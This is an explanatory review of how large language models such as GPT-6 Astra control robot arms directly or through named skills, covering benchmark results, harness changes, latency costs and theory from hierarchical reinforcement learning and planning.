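In one trial with reversed coordinates, Astra tried to move towards a pair of scissors, but the wrist camera showed the near edge of the table. Astra wrote in its note that it had confused forward and back. The software rejected its next target as out of reach, but Astra kept correcting and held the scissors after 19 calls. The description of `move_eef` may have given it a hint, because it listed the limits of each coordinate with their signs reversed.

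When Astra had only the right wrist camera, it sometimes used that arm to look around and the other arm to grasp. The system message had suggested using an idle wrist camera this way. In one scene, Astra used 15 calls rejecting a toy quadcopter, a wrench and a tape measure before it found the corkscrew, and it failed. With a larger budget, it succeeded in 38 calls.

Eight trials per condition are too few to rank the disturbances. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test a trained policy under the same conditions, so we don't know whether Astra recovers better than a trained policy would. Still, the loop can sometimes make up for errors of 10 centimetres, at least when the object doesn't move.

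### Damage on real arms

Zhang and colleagues planned to run RoboDojo's official tests on real arms too, but stopped before finishing them because Astra repeatedly gave physically unreasonable or unsafe commands, some of which damaged hardware. Nobody was hurt. The 33 trials the team kept include one full success, at stacking bowls, and four with partial credit. These trials are a selection from an interrupted series, so they don't give a success rate for Astra on real robots.

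The path planner offered only limited protection because it doesn't guarantee a collision-free path. For example, a free spot behind the wine bottle is a valid target even if the forearm knocks the bottle off the shelf on the way. Zhang and colleagues concluded that robots need independent safety checks and a way to stop the arm, and should not rely on the model's judgement alone.

### How earlier models did

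Kwon, Di Palo and Johns (2024), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Trajectory Generators*, tested whether GPT-4 could control a robot arm in 30 everyday tasks, such as opening a bottle cap. Researchers had often assumed that language models knew too little about physical movement to do this. GPT-4 could call an object detector, which returned a 3D box around each object. It then wrote Python code that computed a long series of gripper positions, and the arm followed them without new observations of the scene.

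In simulation, with exact object positions supplied, GPT-4 succeeded in 57.3% of trials, compared with 22.0% for the prompt from Code as Policies, the 2022 system that writes programs from ready-made functions. That prompt included examples of basic pick-and-place and was nearly perfect at it, but it couldn't handle the more complex tasks. This was an early sign that a fixed set of functions can limit what a model can do.

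GPT-4's main weakness, like Astra's, was inaccurate gripper poses, which caused 48.3% of its failures. Bad plans caused 25.9%. It always tried to grasp a bowl at the centre, where there is nothing to hold, but in one case Kwon and colleagues saw it switch to the rim after two failed attempts and succeed. When GPT-4 had to draw a circle or a five-pointed star, it succeeded in 60% of trials by writing code and in 10% by listing the positions directly.

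*Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (Tsui, Fang and Hwu, January 2026) reported that a general agent given one round of human feedback achieved 88.2% success on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated arm tasks. Scores were much lower in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026), where models from Anthropic and other companies chose one gripper movement at a time from images and force readings. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of 200 trials, and several models completed none. Newer models often reached and touched the object but then failed to grasp or place it.

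A simple measuring tool raised Mythos Preview's success on a set of ten tasks from 6% to 32%. The tool let the model move a small red cross over the image from the gripper's camera and look up which object was there and how far away it was. Depth maps and coloured outlines of objects hardly helped, which suggests that the models needed precise information about one point more than additional pictures.

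Berman and colleagues also let the models supervise MolmoAct, a VLA policy. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the model could accept, edit or replace it. Every model did far better this way than on its own, but worse than MolmoAct without a supervisor. Mythos Preview did worse because it overrode good proposals too often. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, Mythos Preview solved a substantial share. A supervisor is therefore most useful when the policy can't handle a task alone, provided the supervisor can detect this.

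Anthropic had also tested how well Claude could program a robot dog. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees who were not robotics experts worked in two teams, one with Claude and one without. *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) then gave the job to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. For the four tasks that both teams had completed, such as connecting to the dog's camera, Claude needed less than 10 minutes. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without Claude had taken 361.

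But Claude's program couldn't bring a beach ball back to the start. It moved the dog behind the ball and then pushed with too little control, whereas people with a handheld controller could push the ball back after some practice. Ilie and colleagues note that none of their tasks involved low-level control of the dog's movements. The speed record is therefore mostly evidence of Claude's programming ability rather than its ability to control a robot directly.

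### More information and a demonstration

In October 2026, Zhou, Hou and colleagues published wider tests of Astra in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*. Their harness accepts movements of up to 20 centimetres and a quarter turn at a time, relative to the gripper's current pose. They varied the model's input to find out which information it lacked.

On four difficult simulated tasks, Astra succeeded in 47.5% of trials with colour images alone, 60.0% with added data on the position and optics of the cameras, and 67.5% with exact depth maps added to the images. In three examples, Astra's own depth estimates had average errors of 1.9 to 3.8 centimetres. Errors of that size may not matter for putting a block into a bowl, but they are far too large for putting a tube into a rack.

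Touch helped even more. On five tasks that involved contact, success rose from 14% with colour images to 30% with images from touch sensors in the gripper, and to 50% when the harness wrote out the measured forces as numbers instead. Astra could then detect, for example, that a plug was pressing against the edge of a socket, and pull back before trying again.

Demonstrations had opposite effects in the two Astra studies. Zhang and colleagues showed Astra one solution to the same task in a different layout, and success fell from 22.9% to 17.9% with images and gripper poses, and to 12.9% with a text description. Zhou and colleagues also used demonstrations from altered scenes, but on five difficult tasks success rose from 64% to 86% when they combined images, text and movements. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues' harness uses absolute positions. A position copied from another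 layout sends the gripper to the wrong place, while a relative movement such as "10 centimetres down" may still work. The studies also used different tasks and reasoning settings, and neither tested this explanation.

With demonstrations and camera data, Astra then attempted five complete benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it involves | Astra's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | One arm, simple household tasks | 83.5% |
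| RoboTwin 2.0 | Two arms | 76.0% |
| UniVTAC | Touch and insertion | 72.5% |
| RoboDojo | The 42 tasks from the RoboProbe study | 26.9% |
| RoboCasa GR1 | Humanoid hands with fingers | 19.0% |

The RoboDojo result is higher than the 22.48% in the RoboProbe study, but it comes from 10 trials per task instead of 50, and Astra had more help. The same caution applies to the increase from 5.5% on LIBERO in July to 83.5% on LIBERO-Plus. Astra is a newer model, but it also had demonstrations and access to a simulator check for whether the task was complete, which a real kitchen doesn't provide. With humanoid hands, Astra scored far below the best trained policy in the comparison, which reached 60.5%.

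Across the benchmarks, Astra succeeded in 73% of trials that mainly or partly tested its understanding of the task, and in 36% of those that needed precision. Part of this gap comes from the difficult humanoid hands, which were used in nearly half of the precision trials. But the gap also appears within each benchmark that has both kinds of task, such as RoboDojo, where the success rates were 31% and 16%.

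Zhou and colleagues then built 36 scenes with simple goals and awkward geometry, such as moving a long bar through a narrow opening. Astra solved 4 of them without a demonstration and 18 with demonstrations. Many failures came from poor spatial planning. In an earlier test, for example, Astra opened a drawer, which then blocked its way to the bowl it was supposed to put inside.

On a real two-armed robot, Astra succeeded in 10 of 25 trials without a demonstration and in 20 of 25 with one. It put a small block into a bowl every time. Without a demonstration, it never grasped a mango that lay next to a peach and was too long for the gripper. It had to approach at an angle and turn the gripper to fit around the mango's shorter side. After one demonstration, it succeeded in three of five attempts. While swapping fruit and vegetables on a shelf, it once knocked over the whole shelf. These results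 are better than those from the interrupted RoboProbe trials, but the tasks were different and collisions still occurred.

### Slow decisions and moving objects

In the tests by Berman and colleagues, a model usually needed 5 to 15 seconds to respond to one or two images without extended reasoning, and 15 to 60 seconds with extensive reasoning. An arm can hold still during that time, and the mug will stay on the table, but a legged robot has to keep its balance. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing takes about 83 commands per second. The models managed 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Even with the simulation paused while the models worked out the next command, no model got a humanoid to stand up.

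Waiting for the model also slows robot arms. Zhou and colleagues report that trials averaged 7.8 minutes on LIBERO-Plus, roughly 9 times as long as a group of trained policies took, and 28.4 minutes on RoboDojo, more than 10 times as long. Some trials on the real robot took about 20 minutes. With colour images alone, a trial on the four difficult tasks used about a million tokens, the units of text and image data for which AI companies charge. Each turn costs money, so queuing several commands in one turn saved a lot in RoboCurve's bottle experiment. But the arm then moves for longer before the model can correct it.

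Moving objects make this trade-off harder. If a belt carries a mug at 5 centimetres a second, the mug travels 25 to 75 centimetres while the model spends 5 to 15 seconds on its next command. The model has to aim at where the mug will be, and it can't adjust during the final approach. Astra scored 4 out of 100 points on a RoboDojo task that involved picking an object off a conveyor belt. The four strongest trained policies scored 0, so speed alone doesn't solve the problem. In separate runs on real robots, operators working with Zhang and colleagues noted that Astra sometimes described a correction too late to carry it out.

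### Writing a fast controller for the piano

A model can avoid the delay by writing a program that makes the quick decisions, as Astra did in the piano test by Zhang and colleagues. One performance in that test lasts about 8 seconds and consists of 161 hand positions, each lasting 0.05 seconds. Even at 5 seconds per response, choosing these positions one at a time would take more than 13 minutes. Astra instead improved its program between attempts, using a list of the keys that had sounded.

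The team measured each performance with an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect performance and falls with wrong or missing notes. On a two-handed version of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", Astra reached 0.902 after 33 attempts and 34 minutes. A controller trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.886 in the same setup. On a much harder excerpt from a Chopin nocturne, Astra reached only 0.599 after 150 attempts. Zhang and colleagues had withheld human fingerings and the trained controller's solution, so Astra had to work out the hand movements itself.

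Piano keys stay in place, which makes this an easier test of speed than catching something on a conveyor belt. Astra did about as well when it submitted a fixed list of joint positions that the hands played back without feedback, scoring 0.920 on the two-handed piece. The test shows that a slow model can prepare fast and accurate movements if it can practise first, but it doesn't show that the model's programs can react to surprises.

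The finished controller also performed unevenly on new music. It scored 0.903 on a C major scale that it had never played, but 0.556 on a D major scale, which includes black keys. When the team shifted the original tune up by two semitones, the score dropped from 0.902 to 0.683. Astra wasn't allowed to revise the program for these tests, and doing so might have raised the lower scores.

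## What does a coarser set of actions gain and lose in theory?

A slow model gets more done if each decision covers several seconds of movement, but it gives up control over what happens during those seconds. Researchers in automated planning and in reinforcement learning, where software learns from rewards, studied this trade-off long before language models controlled robots, and some of their results are exact.

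### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave skills a mathematical form. They defined an *option* as a start condition, an internal policy and a stopping rule:

$$o = \langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle$$

The set $\mathcal{I}$ contains the states in which the robot may start the option. The policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each primitive action in each state, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the option stops when the robot reaches state $s$. For `pick(mug)`, $\mathcal{I}$ might contain the states in which the mug is within reach and the gripper is empty. The policy controls the arm, and $\beta$ equals 1 once the gripper holds the mug or the mug has rolled out of reach.

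In this theory, a *primitive action* is the choice for a single time step, such as the next joint target, and is much smaller than the primitives in a robot programmer's library. It is an option that always stops after one step, so the same equations cover primitive actions and longer options.

### What the agent loses

The *value* $V(s)$ of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there on, with each later step counting less by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Let $V^*$ be the best value that any policy over primitive actions can reach, and $V^*_{\mathcal{O}}$ the best value for an agent that can choose only from a set of options $\mathcal{O}$. Then, in every state,

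$$V^*_{\mathcal{O}}(s) \le V^*(s).$$

The inequality holds because an option acts only through primitive actions, so an agent that chooses those actions directly could make the same choices. But the inequality compares only the best possible policies. It assumes that the agent sees the full state and can choose at every time step, and it doesn't account for how hard the best policy is to find.

Sutton and colleagues illustrate both the gain and the loss with a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Each room has two options, one leading to each of its two exits. When the goal is in a hallway, planning with options takes two rounds of calculation, because each round extends the plan by a whole room, compared with one cell for primitive actions. When the goal is in the middle of a room, planning with the hallway options alone never solves the task, because those options all end in hallways.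 Adding the four primitive actions makes the task solvable, and the planner still finds nearly correct values everywhere by the fourth round.

Letting a robot choose individual movements as well as skills also makes the search larger. Ten usable skills at each of eight steps give $10^8$ possible sequences, while just two possible movements at each of 1,500 time steps give $2^{1500}$, or about $10^{451}$. A planner doesn't have to try them all, and one that considers skills first may find a good plan quickly. But *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that an agent with both options and primitive actions has more choices at each step and must again search the full space of policies, which can slow learning. Sutton and colleagues note the same problem in planning with too many ready-made action sequences.

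### Eight skills or 1,500 movements

Suppose the robot needs one minute to put the mug beside the bottle. At 25 decisions a second, that makes $60 \times 25 = 1{,}500$ choices. Suppose eight skills cover the same minute, and each works 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all eight work is

$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66.$$

If the robot detects every failure and can retry each skill once, with the same 95% chance of success, a skill fails only when both attempts fail. Its success rate becomes $1 - 0.05^2 = 0.9975$, and the whole task succeeds with probability $0.9975^8 \approx 0.98$. A robot that makes 1,500 choices with no chance of recovery must get each one right with probability $0.66^{1/1500} \approx 0.9997$ to complete the task even 66% of the time.

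| How the agent controls the minute | Choices | Success needed or assumed per choice | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills, no second attempt | 8 | 95% | 66% |
| Skills, one retry after a detected failure | 8 | 95% per attempt | 98% |
| One gripper target per second, no recovery | 60 | 99.3% | 66% |
| One movement every 0.04 seconds, no recovery | 1,500 | 99.97% | 66% |

The third row is the closest to how GPT-6 Astra controls an arm.

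The 98% figure assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but a gripper that slipped off a wet mug may slip again for the same reason. If the second attempt works only half the time, the task succeeds 82% of the time. The figure also assumes that every failure is detected, since an undetected failure doesn't get a second attempt.

The skills contain the same 1,500 movements, about 188 each. If the robot couldn't recover from a failed movement, each movement would need to be 99.97% reliable, the figure in the last row, for a skill to succeed 95% of the time. Calling `pick(mug)` assigns its movements to a component that someone has already programmed, trained or tested, and gives the agent natural points at which to check the result, but the name alone doesn't make the movements more reliable.

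### Small errors and feedback

The calculation for 1,500 movements treats each one as either correct or fatal, which is unfair to fine control. Most errors in a reaching movement are a few millimetres, and the next movement can correct them. Let $e_t$ be the gripper's distance from where it should be at step $t$. In a simple model,

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is the new error at each step and $a$ is the share of the old error that remains. If each step adds at most 1 millimetre and feedback removes half of the existing error, so that $a = 0.5$, the error never exceeds 2 millimetres, however long the task lasts. If $a = 1$, the errors can add up to 1.5 metres in a minute. If $a = 1.01$, a single error of 1 millimetre grows to about 12 millimetres in ten seconds and 1.7 metres in thirty.

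So the number of movements matters less than whether errors shrink and how many choices the robot can't undo. If only five of the 1,500 choices are irreversible, such as letting go of the mug or swinging the forearm past the bottle, each of those five must succeed 92% of the time for the task to succeed 66% of the time.

Feedback helps only if the policy makes the right corrections. A policy trained by imitation may not have learned them, because its training recordings mostly show an expert who is already in a good position. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a simple learned policy's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system is stable by itself. When the actions are discrete, the growth is at most polynomial. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out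 exponential growth.

This is an argument for letting the high-level agent choose skills from a list, because that choice is discrete. But if the chosen skill is a trained policy that outputs continuous movements, the problem remains within that skill. The theorem also concerns imitation, so it doesn't directly cover a general model like Astra.

In the same work, sending no commands at all initially produced larger errors than the learned policies did. But those errors didn't accumulate, and in the end it did better than every learned policy tested. That makes it less surprising that *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends action chunking, in which a policy commits to several movements at once and so has fewer chances to make a harmful correction.

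Chunking has the same kind of value gap as options. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) points out that the best value with fixed sequences is at most the best value with single steps, and that the loss appears where the robot has to react to unpredictable events. But the sequences make learning more stable on long tasks, because each estimate of future reward depends on fewer other estimates. The paper therefore uses both fixed sequences and single steps.

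### Stopping a skill early

Part of the loss from options comes from finishing them. An agent that has worked out the value of each option can keep checking whether the current one is still worth continuing. Let $Q^\mu(s,o)$ be the value of continuing with option $o$ in state $s$, and $V^\mu(s)$ the value of choosing again with the agent's policy $\mu$. Sutton and colleagues prove that if the agent stops whenever

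$$Q^\mu(s,o) < V^\mu(s),$$

it does at least as well from every state, and strictly better from any state where such a stop may occur.

In one example, an agent crosses an open area using seven options, each leading to a landmark. Going from landmark to landmark takes 600 steps. With early stopping, the agent can switch options before it reaches a landmark and needs only 474 steps, while the best route with primitive actions takes 425. Early stopping therefore saves 126 of the 175 extra steps without any new skills. In another example, the agent has to move a weight from position 0 to position 2, but one option brings it to a halt at position 1. Running each option to the end takes over 200 steps, and early stopping reduces this to 121.

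These agents only have to compare two stored numbers, which they can do at every step. A language model that takes ten seconds to respond is too slow to do that, so a robot would need a faster program for the comparison. The proof also assumes exact values and a fixed policy for choosing options. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) notes that neither assumption holds while the agent is learning, because the values are estimates and the policy keeps changing.

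Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate the loss from finishing every skill from the loss due to having *learned* under that rule. In a small grid world, they calculate the average number of steps to the goal exactly:

| | Finishes every skill | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained to finish every skill | 12 | 11 |
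| Agent trained to choose again at every step | 14 | 8 |

Letting the first agent choose again before it finishes a skill saves only one step, and retraining it saves three more. But the retrained agent does worst if it has to finish its skills, because it starts some that are worthwhile only if it can abandon them. A planner that works well with one interface may therefore do badly with another that offers the same skills but updates it less often.

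In simulated control tasks, Liu and Jing also let trained agents choose a skill again at every step, without retraining them. Success rose from 49.1% to 72.1% on one task with an ant-like robot, but by only two to three percentage points on three others, including one with a robot arm. Agents that could switch skills at every step from the start of training learned less well, since following a skill to its end helps them discover useful states. The theory supports committing to each skill during training and switching freely afterwards. But its guarantee covers only hierarchies with two levels, and Liu and Jing give a counterexample with more levels in which free switching worsens performance.

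### Plans that work in words but not in geometry

So far, the agent could always carry out the skills it chose. Now suppose the gap between the wine bottle and the side wall of the shelf is 10 centimetres wide. The mug is 8 centimetres wide, so the plan `pick(mug)`, `place(mug, shelf, beside=bottle)` looks fine. But the robot can only hold this mug by its left and right sides, and each finger is 2 centimetres thick, so the mug and fingers together need 12 centimetres. No arm movement can make this plan work, but the robot could move the bottle a little first and then place the mug.

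This example violates the *downward refinement property*, which Bacchus and Yang named in *The Downward Refinement Property* (1991). A hierarchy has this property if, whenever a concrete solution exists, a planner can turn every abstract plan into a concrete one without changing the abstract plan. Here a solution exists, but the first abstract plan cannot be made concrete. The planner has to detect this, return to the level of words and try another plan.

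When the property holds, hierarchy can greatly reduce search. For a task of nine steps with ten possible actions at each step, a direct search may have to examine $10^9$ sequences. A hierarchical planner might first examine up to $10^3$ sequences to find an abstract plan of three steps, and then up to $3 \times 10^3$ more to fill in each step with three smaller ones, for a total of 4,000. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* shows that hierarchy can reduce an exponential search to a linear one, but notes that its assumptions would be hard to guarantee in general.

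Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, calculated the average cost when only some plans work out. They assume that a planner can fill in each plan in $B$ ways at the next level of detail, and that each resulting plan has a probability $p$ of being refinable in turn. The cost depends on $p$ as follows:

- If $p = 1$, the property holds and the planner never has to go back.
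- If $p$ is below $1/B$, most plans are bad, but the planner finds out quickly because few of them survive even one more level. The cost grows at the same rate as with $p = 1$.
- If $p$ lies between $1/B$ and 1, bad plans can survive for several levels before they fail. With $n$ levels, the extra search grows roughly as $(pB)^n$. For $B = 10$ and $p = 0.5$, each additional level multiplies it by about five.

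Within this last range, the search gets harder as $p$ rises, then easier again as bad plans become rare. Since $B$ is usually large, most imperfect hierarchies fall into this range. In the paper's experiments, abstraction made planning more efficient only when most abstract plans were refinable, and otherwise it sometimes slowed planning.

Their model also assumes that the planner can fill in each step separately. This is often false for a robot arm, because how it grips the mug determines where it can put the mug down. If two of the three-step subproblems in the example above interact, the planner has to solve them together, searching up to $10^6$ sequences instead of $2 \times 10^3$.

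Bacchus and Yang found that a hierarchy usually works better if plans become more likely to succeed as the planner adds detail. The checks that most often fail should therefore come early. For the mug, a quick comparison of the gap with the width of the mug *and* the gripper would reject the bad plan before the robot plans any grips or paths.

### Bounds on the loss

Even if the robot can carry out every abstract plan, the best of these plans may still be worse than the best direct control. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, give an upper limit for this loss. In their setup, a high-level policy chooses a goal every $c$ steps, and a low-level policy turns the goal into movements. They ask whether, for every possible behaviour over those $c$ steps, some goal makes the robot do nearly the same thing. They measure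 the difference between the resulting states by *total variation*, which is 0 if the two behaviours lead to the same states with the same probabilities and 1 if they never lead to the same state. If a weighted average of this difference is at most $\epsilon$ for every starting state and every behaviour, then

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^c)}\,\epsilon,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and rewards depend only on the state.

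With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, an agent can collect at most 100 points. For $c = 10$, the factor in front of $\epsilon$ is about 2,070, so $\epsilon$ must be below 0.005 to guarantee a loss of no more than 10 points. If `pick(mug)` always grips the rim and no command grips the handle, $\epsilon$ is close to 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The actual loss may still be small, because the condition covers every behaviour, and a missing command for throwing the mug counts as much as a missing grip. The formula also compares the hierarchy with an ideal agent that chooses a new behaviour only every $c$ steps.

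Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, start from a simplified model of the task with a finite number $\bar{S}$ of abstract states, each of which stands for a region of physical states. The model predicts how much reward each abstract action brings and how likely it is to lead to each neighbouring region, with later arrivals counting less. Suppose that for every abstract action there is a real skill that falls short of the predicted reward by at most $\alpha$ and of the predicted arrivals by at most $\beta$, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model also never underestimates what the robot can do, the loss is at most

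$$\frac{\alpha(1-\bar\gamma) + \beta\bar{S}}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-\bar\gamma)},$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is the discount factor of the simplified model.

The number of physical states doesn't appear in this formula, so it works even for a robot with infinitely many possible arm positions. The robot can also learn each skill separately. But the required precision is extreme. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\bar\gamma = 0.9$, ten abstract states and no error in the rewards, $\beta$ must be at most 0.00001 to guarantee a loss of no more than 10 points out of 100. These bounds are more useful for showing which properties matter than for estimating how much a particular robot loses.

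One such property is that a skill must work from every point where the robot can enter a region. In an example from Cipollone and colleagues, the same exit is 11 steps from one entrance and 21 from another. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the discounted chance of reaching it is 0.57 from the first entrance and 0.34 from the second, so a single prediction of 0.6 would be nearly right for the first but far too high for the second. Their model can therefore take into account which region the robot came from. They also prove that skills shorten the planning problem only if the robot stays in each region for a while and rewards are rare. Putting an empty mug on a shelf fits these conditions, but carrying a full one without spilling fits them less well because every moment of the journey matters.

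An agent limited to perfectly reliable skills can still miss half the available reward. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a task of $H$ steps with two equally good exits. Each skill reaches one particular exit with certainty, but takes $H/2$ steps. A shortcut leads to one exit or the other at random in two steps. An agent with direct control takes the shortcut and earns almost $H$ points. An agent with the two skills can't use it, because each skill must end at its own exit, so it earns $H/2$. This loss comes entirely from defining each skill's goal as one particular exit.

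Coarse actions have an advantage when the agent plans with imperfect predictions. According to *Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (2021), the upper limit on the loss from prediction errors can be lower for options (skills that span several steps) than for primitive actions, because each prediction covers a longer period and the agent chains fewer of them together. This advantage depends on the predictions for whole skills being accurate enough. It is usually harder to predict that a robot will leave a mug standing on a shelf than that its gripper will move down two centimetres.

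## Which interface gets more tasks done?

In theory, an agent that chooses its own movements can match any agent limited to skills, as long as it finds the right movements. In controlled tests, language models from 2024 and 2025 wrote robot programs that succeeded more often when they had ready-made functions, while GPT-6 Astra gained nothing measurable from named skills that only relabelled its own movements. Astra gained much more from better information about where objects were and, on some tasks, from a trained policy.

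### Ready-made functions and low-level ones

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 language models wrote robot programs with different sets of functions. The seven simulated tasks included lifting a cube, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg and passing an object between two arms, with 100 trials per task in each tier of the test. A high-level function combined perception, geometry and movement in one call. With low-level functions, the program had to combine these steps itself, for example by calling a network that outlines a named object in the image and then a solver that calculates the joint angles.

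| Tier | Functions | Object positions | Examples of use | What the model receives after its program has run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | Exact, from the simulator | No | Nothing, the trial ends |
| S2 | High-level | Estimated from camera data | No | Nothing |
| S3 | Low-level | Estimated | Yes | Nothing |
| S4 | Low-level | Estimated | No | Nothing |
| M1 | High-level | Estimated | No | Printed output and error messages |
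| M2 | High-level | Estimated | No | The same, plus a new camera image |
| M3 | High-level | Estimated | No | The same as M1, plus a written description of what changed in the scene |
| M4 | Low-level | Estimated | Yes | The same as M3 |

Average success rose at every step from S4 to S1, but only the step from S3 to S2 replaced low-level functions with high-level ones. The step from S4 to S3 gave the model worked examples, and the step from S2 to S1 gave it exact object positions. The models had examples in S3 but not in S2, which should have favoured the low-level functions, yet the high-level ones still did better. Low-level programs also crashed more often, but according to Fu and colleagues this explains only part of the difference.

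Seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years of robot programming experience, wrote programs using the same functions. Their programs succeeded in 88.5% of trials on average, and no model matched that rate with a single attempt in S4. The comparison favors the programmers, because they could run and debug their code before the test.

Gemini-3-Pro, the strongest of the 12 models, did better with low-level functions when it had feedback and repeated attempts (M4) than with high-level functions and a single attempt (S2). With the same feedback, low-level functions could match high-level ones. Without ready-made functions, then, this model mostly just needed more attempts. Fu and colleagues show this only for Gemini-3-Pro, and extra attempts may not be enough for weaker models.

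Adding raw camera images to the text output that the models received as feedback (M2) made results worse, but adding a second model's written description of the changes improved them. Fu and colleagues suspect the images hurt because models have had little training in writing code while looking at pictures of the result.

They then built an agent that drafts nine candidate programs at each turn and combines them. It also has nine helper functions that Gemini-3-Pro extracted from successful low-level programs. The agent matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. On another task, picking up a soda can with a mobile robot, it succeeded in 72% of 25 trials, the same as the human program, while a single low-level attempt succeeded in 32%. The agent partly replaced the missing human-made functions with its own, but it needed many more model calls.

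### Named skills for GPT-6 Astra

In *JustRUA*, Wang and colleagues gave Astra a dozen named skills, such as `pick`, `place` and `handover`, in addition to plain gripper targets, and tested it in 111 simulated episodes covering all 42 RoboDojo tasks. Including partial credit, Astra scored 34.6 out of 100 with the skills and 38.0 with plain targets alone. The complete success rates were 29.2% and 31.0%, respectively.

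Both versions used the 20-step cap on motions, but they differed slightly in how often Astra could correct itself. With plain targets, Astra received new images after each capped motion. With skills, the cap applied to each stage separately, and the next stage started only if the arm had come within 1 centimetre and 5 degrees of its target. A `pick` call moves the gripper, closes it and lifts it, so it could cover more movement before Astra received new images.

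Wang and colleagues ran each version only once. They estimate that a score on these episodes has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If the errors of the two runs were independent, the standard deviation of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{2.6^2 + 2.6^2} \approx 3.7 \text{ points},$$

which is more than the gap of 3.4. But both versions faced the same scenes, and that removes some of the noise. In eight earlier rounds, Astra's scores at two reasoning settings rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.84. If the same correlation held here, the standard deviation would shrink to $2.6\sqrt{2(1-0.84)} \approx 1.5$ points and the gap would look real. A large benefit from these skills is unlikely, but the evidence that they do harm is weak.

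The skills changed how Astra worked. In the 42 episodes that a second model reviewed on video, Astra moved an arm to get a better view 211 times with skills and 59 times without. It dropped 35 objects with skills and 26 without, and closed its gripper on nothing 47 times in each version. With skills, the score was 11 points higher on memory tasks but 19 points lower on generalization tasks.

Unlike `pick(mug)` in the earlier examples, these skills required Astra to work out the gripper's position itself. Astra had to name the object in each call, but the name only recorded its intention and did not affect the movement. If Astra misjudged the mug's position by 5 centimetres, `pick` would miss the mug, just as a movement to a plain target would. The test shows that naming a movement adds little when the model still has to choose the movement. It does not show whether Astra would benefit from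 a skill that finds the mug and selects a grip.

Wang and colleagues also let a coding agent write its own skills and revise them over five rounds, using scores, logs and videos of earlier runs. Several revisions made a skill stop early so that Astra could check the result. In the reviewed episodes, empty grasps fell from 47 to 33 and collisions between the two arms fell from 6 to 0, but the score was 37.0, about the same as with plain targets. Astra used the new skills for only a small share of its commands, and the coding agent had practised each task just once.

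### From 29.7 to 50.3 points

Other changes to the harness made a much bigger difference. Each row in the table adds one change to the row above.

| Change | Score | Minimum cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness from the RoboProbe study | 29.7 | not reported |
| Astra keeps all images from the episode | 34.7 | $3.76 |
| Each motion stops after 20 control steps | 38.0 | $4.94 |
| Astra receives readings from sensors in the gripper | 39.8 | $5.51 |
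| Astra receives depth images predicted from the colour images | 42.4 | $7.74 |
| Astra may write code to calculate positions, and the limit of 100 decisions is gone | 50.3 | $12.53 |

With the full history instead of the last two sets of images, Astra could use earlier images of an object that the arm now covered. Wang and colleagues also moved Astra into Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, but this brought no gain without the full history.

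The cap on motions helped most with precision tasks, where the score rose from 9.4 to 25.0. It cut short the path planner's wild motions and let Astra look more often during ordinary movements.

The sensors let Astra detect whether it was holding something. Before this change, the harness reported the gripper opening Astra had commanded, not the actual opening. In one trial, Astra commanded an opening of 0.24, but a tube between the fingers stopped them at 0.44, and they pressed on it with about 25 newtons on each side.

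The depth images came from a separate network that estimates distance from a single colour image. Its estimates were off by tens of centimetres, but it usually identified which surfaces were nearer. The depth images still reduced empty grasps from 41 to 16 in the reviewed episodes. Using exact depth from the simulator instead raised the score from 42.4 to 46.0.

In the last step, Astra could calculate positions from the images. Suppose it sees one end of a tube at a certain pixel and knows that the tube lies on a table of height $h$. The camera's position $c$ and the direction $d$ of the line of sight through that pixel follow from the camera data. The line meets the table at

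$$p = c + \frac{h - c_z}{d_z}\,d,$$

where $c_z$ and $d_z$ are the vertical parts of $c$ and $d$. For an object at an unknown height, Astra compared the lines of sight from two cameras and looked for the point where they met. In 93% of the times it ran code in the reviewed episodes, it was doing this kind of geometry.

Code helped with the tube rack task, which Astra had failed in all 50 trials with the original harness. In one scene, its score rose from 40 with depth images alone to 100 with code, and it needed fewer decisions. But across all episodes, the gain may have come largely from lifting the limit on decisions. The score rose by 21 points on long tasks and 15 on memory tasks, which need many decisions, but fell by 5 on generalization tasks. In a separate test without code, letting Astra send up to four movements per decision raised the score from 38.0 to 42.0. Most of that gain came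 from six episodes that had previously run out of decisions.

More information didn't always help. Wang and colleagues used another network to propose grips and marked in the images which surfaces each arm could reach. They tried four ways of presenting this information, and none worked better than depth images alone. Perhaps Astra rarely needed it, since a list of possible grips is useful only just before a grasp, while the extra images and text came with every decision.

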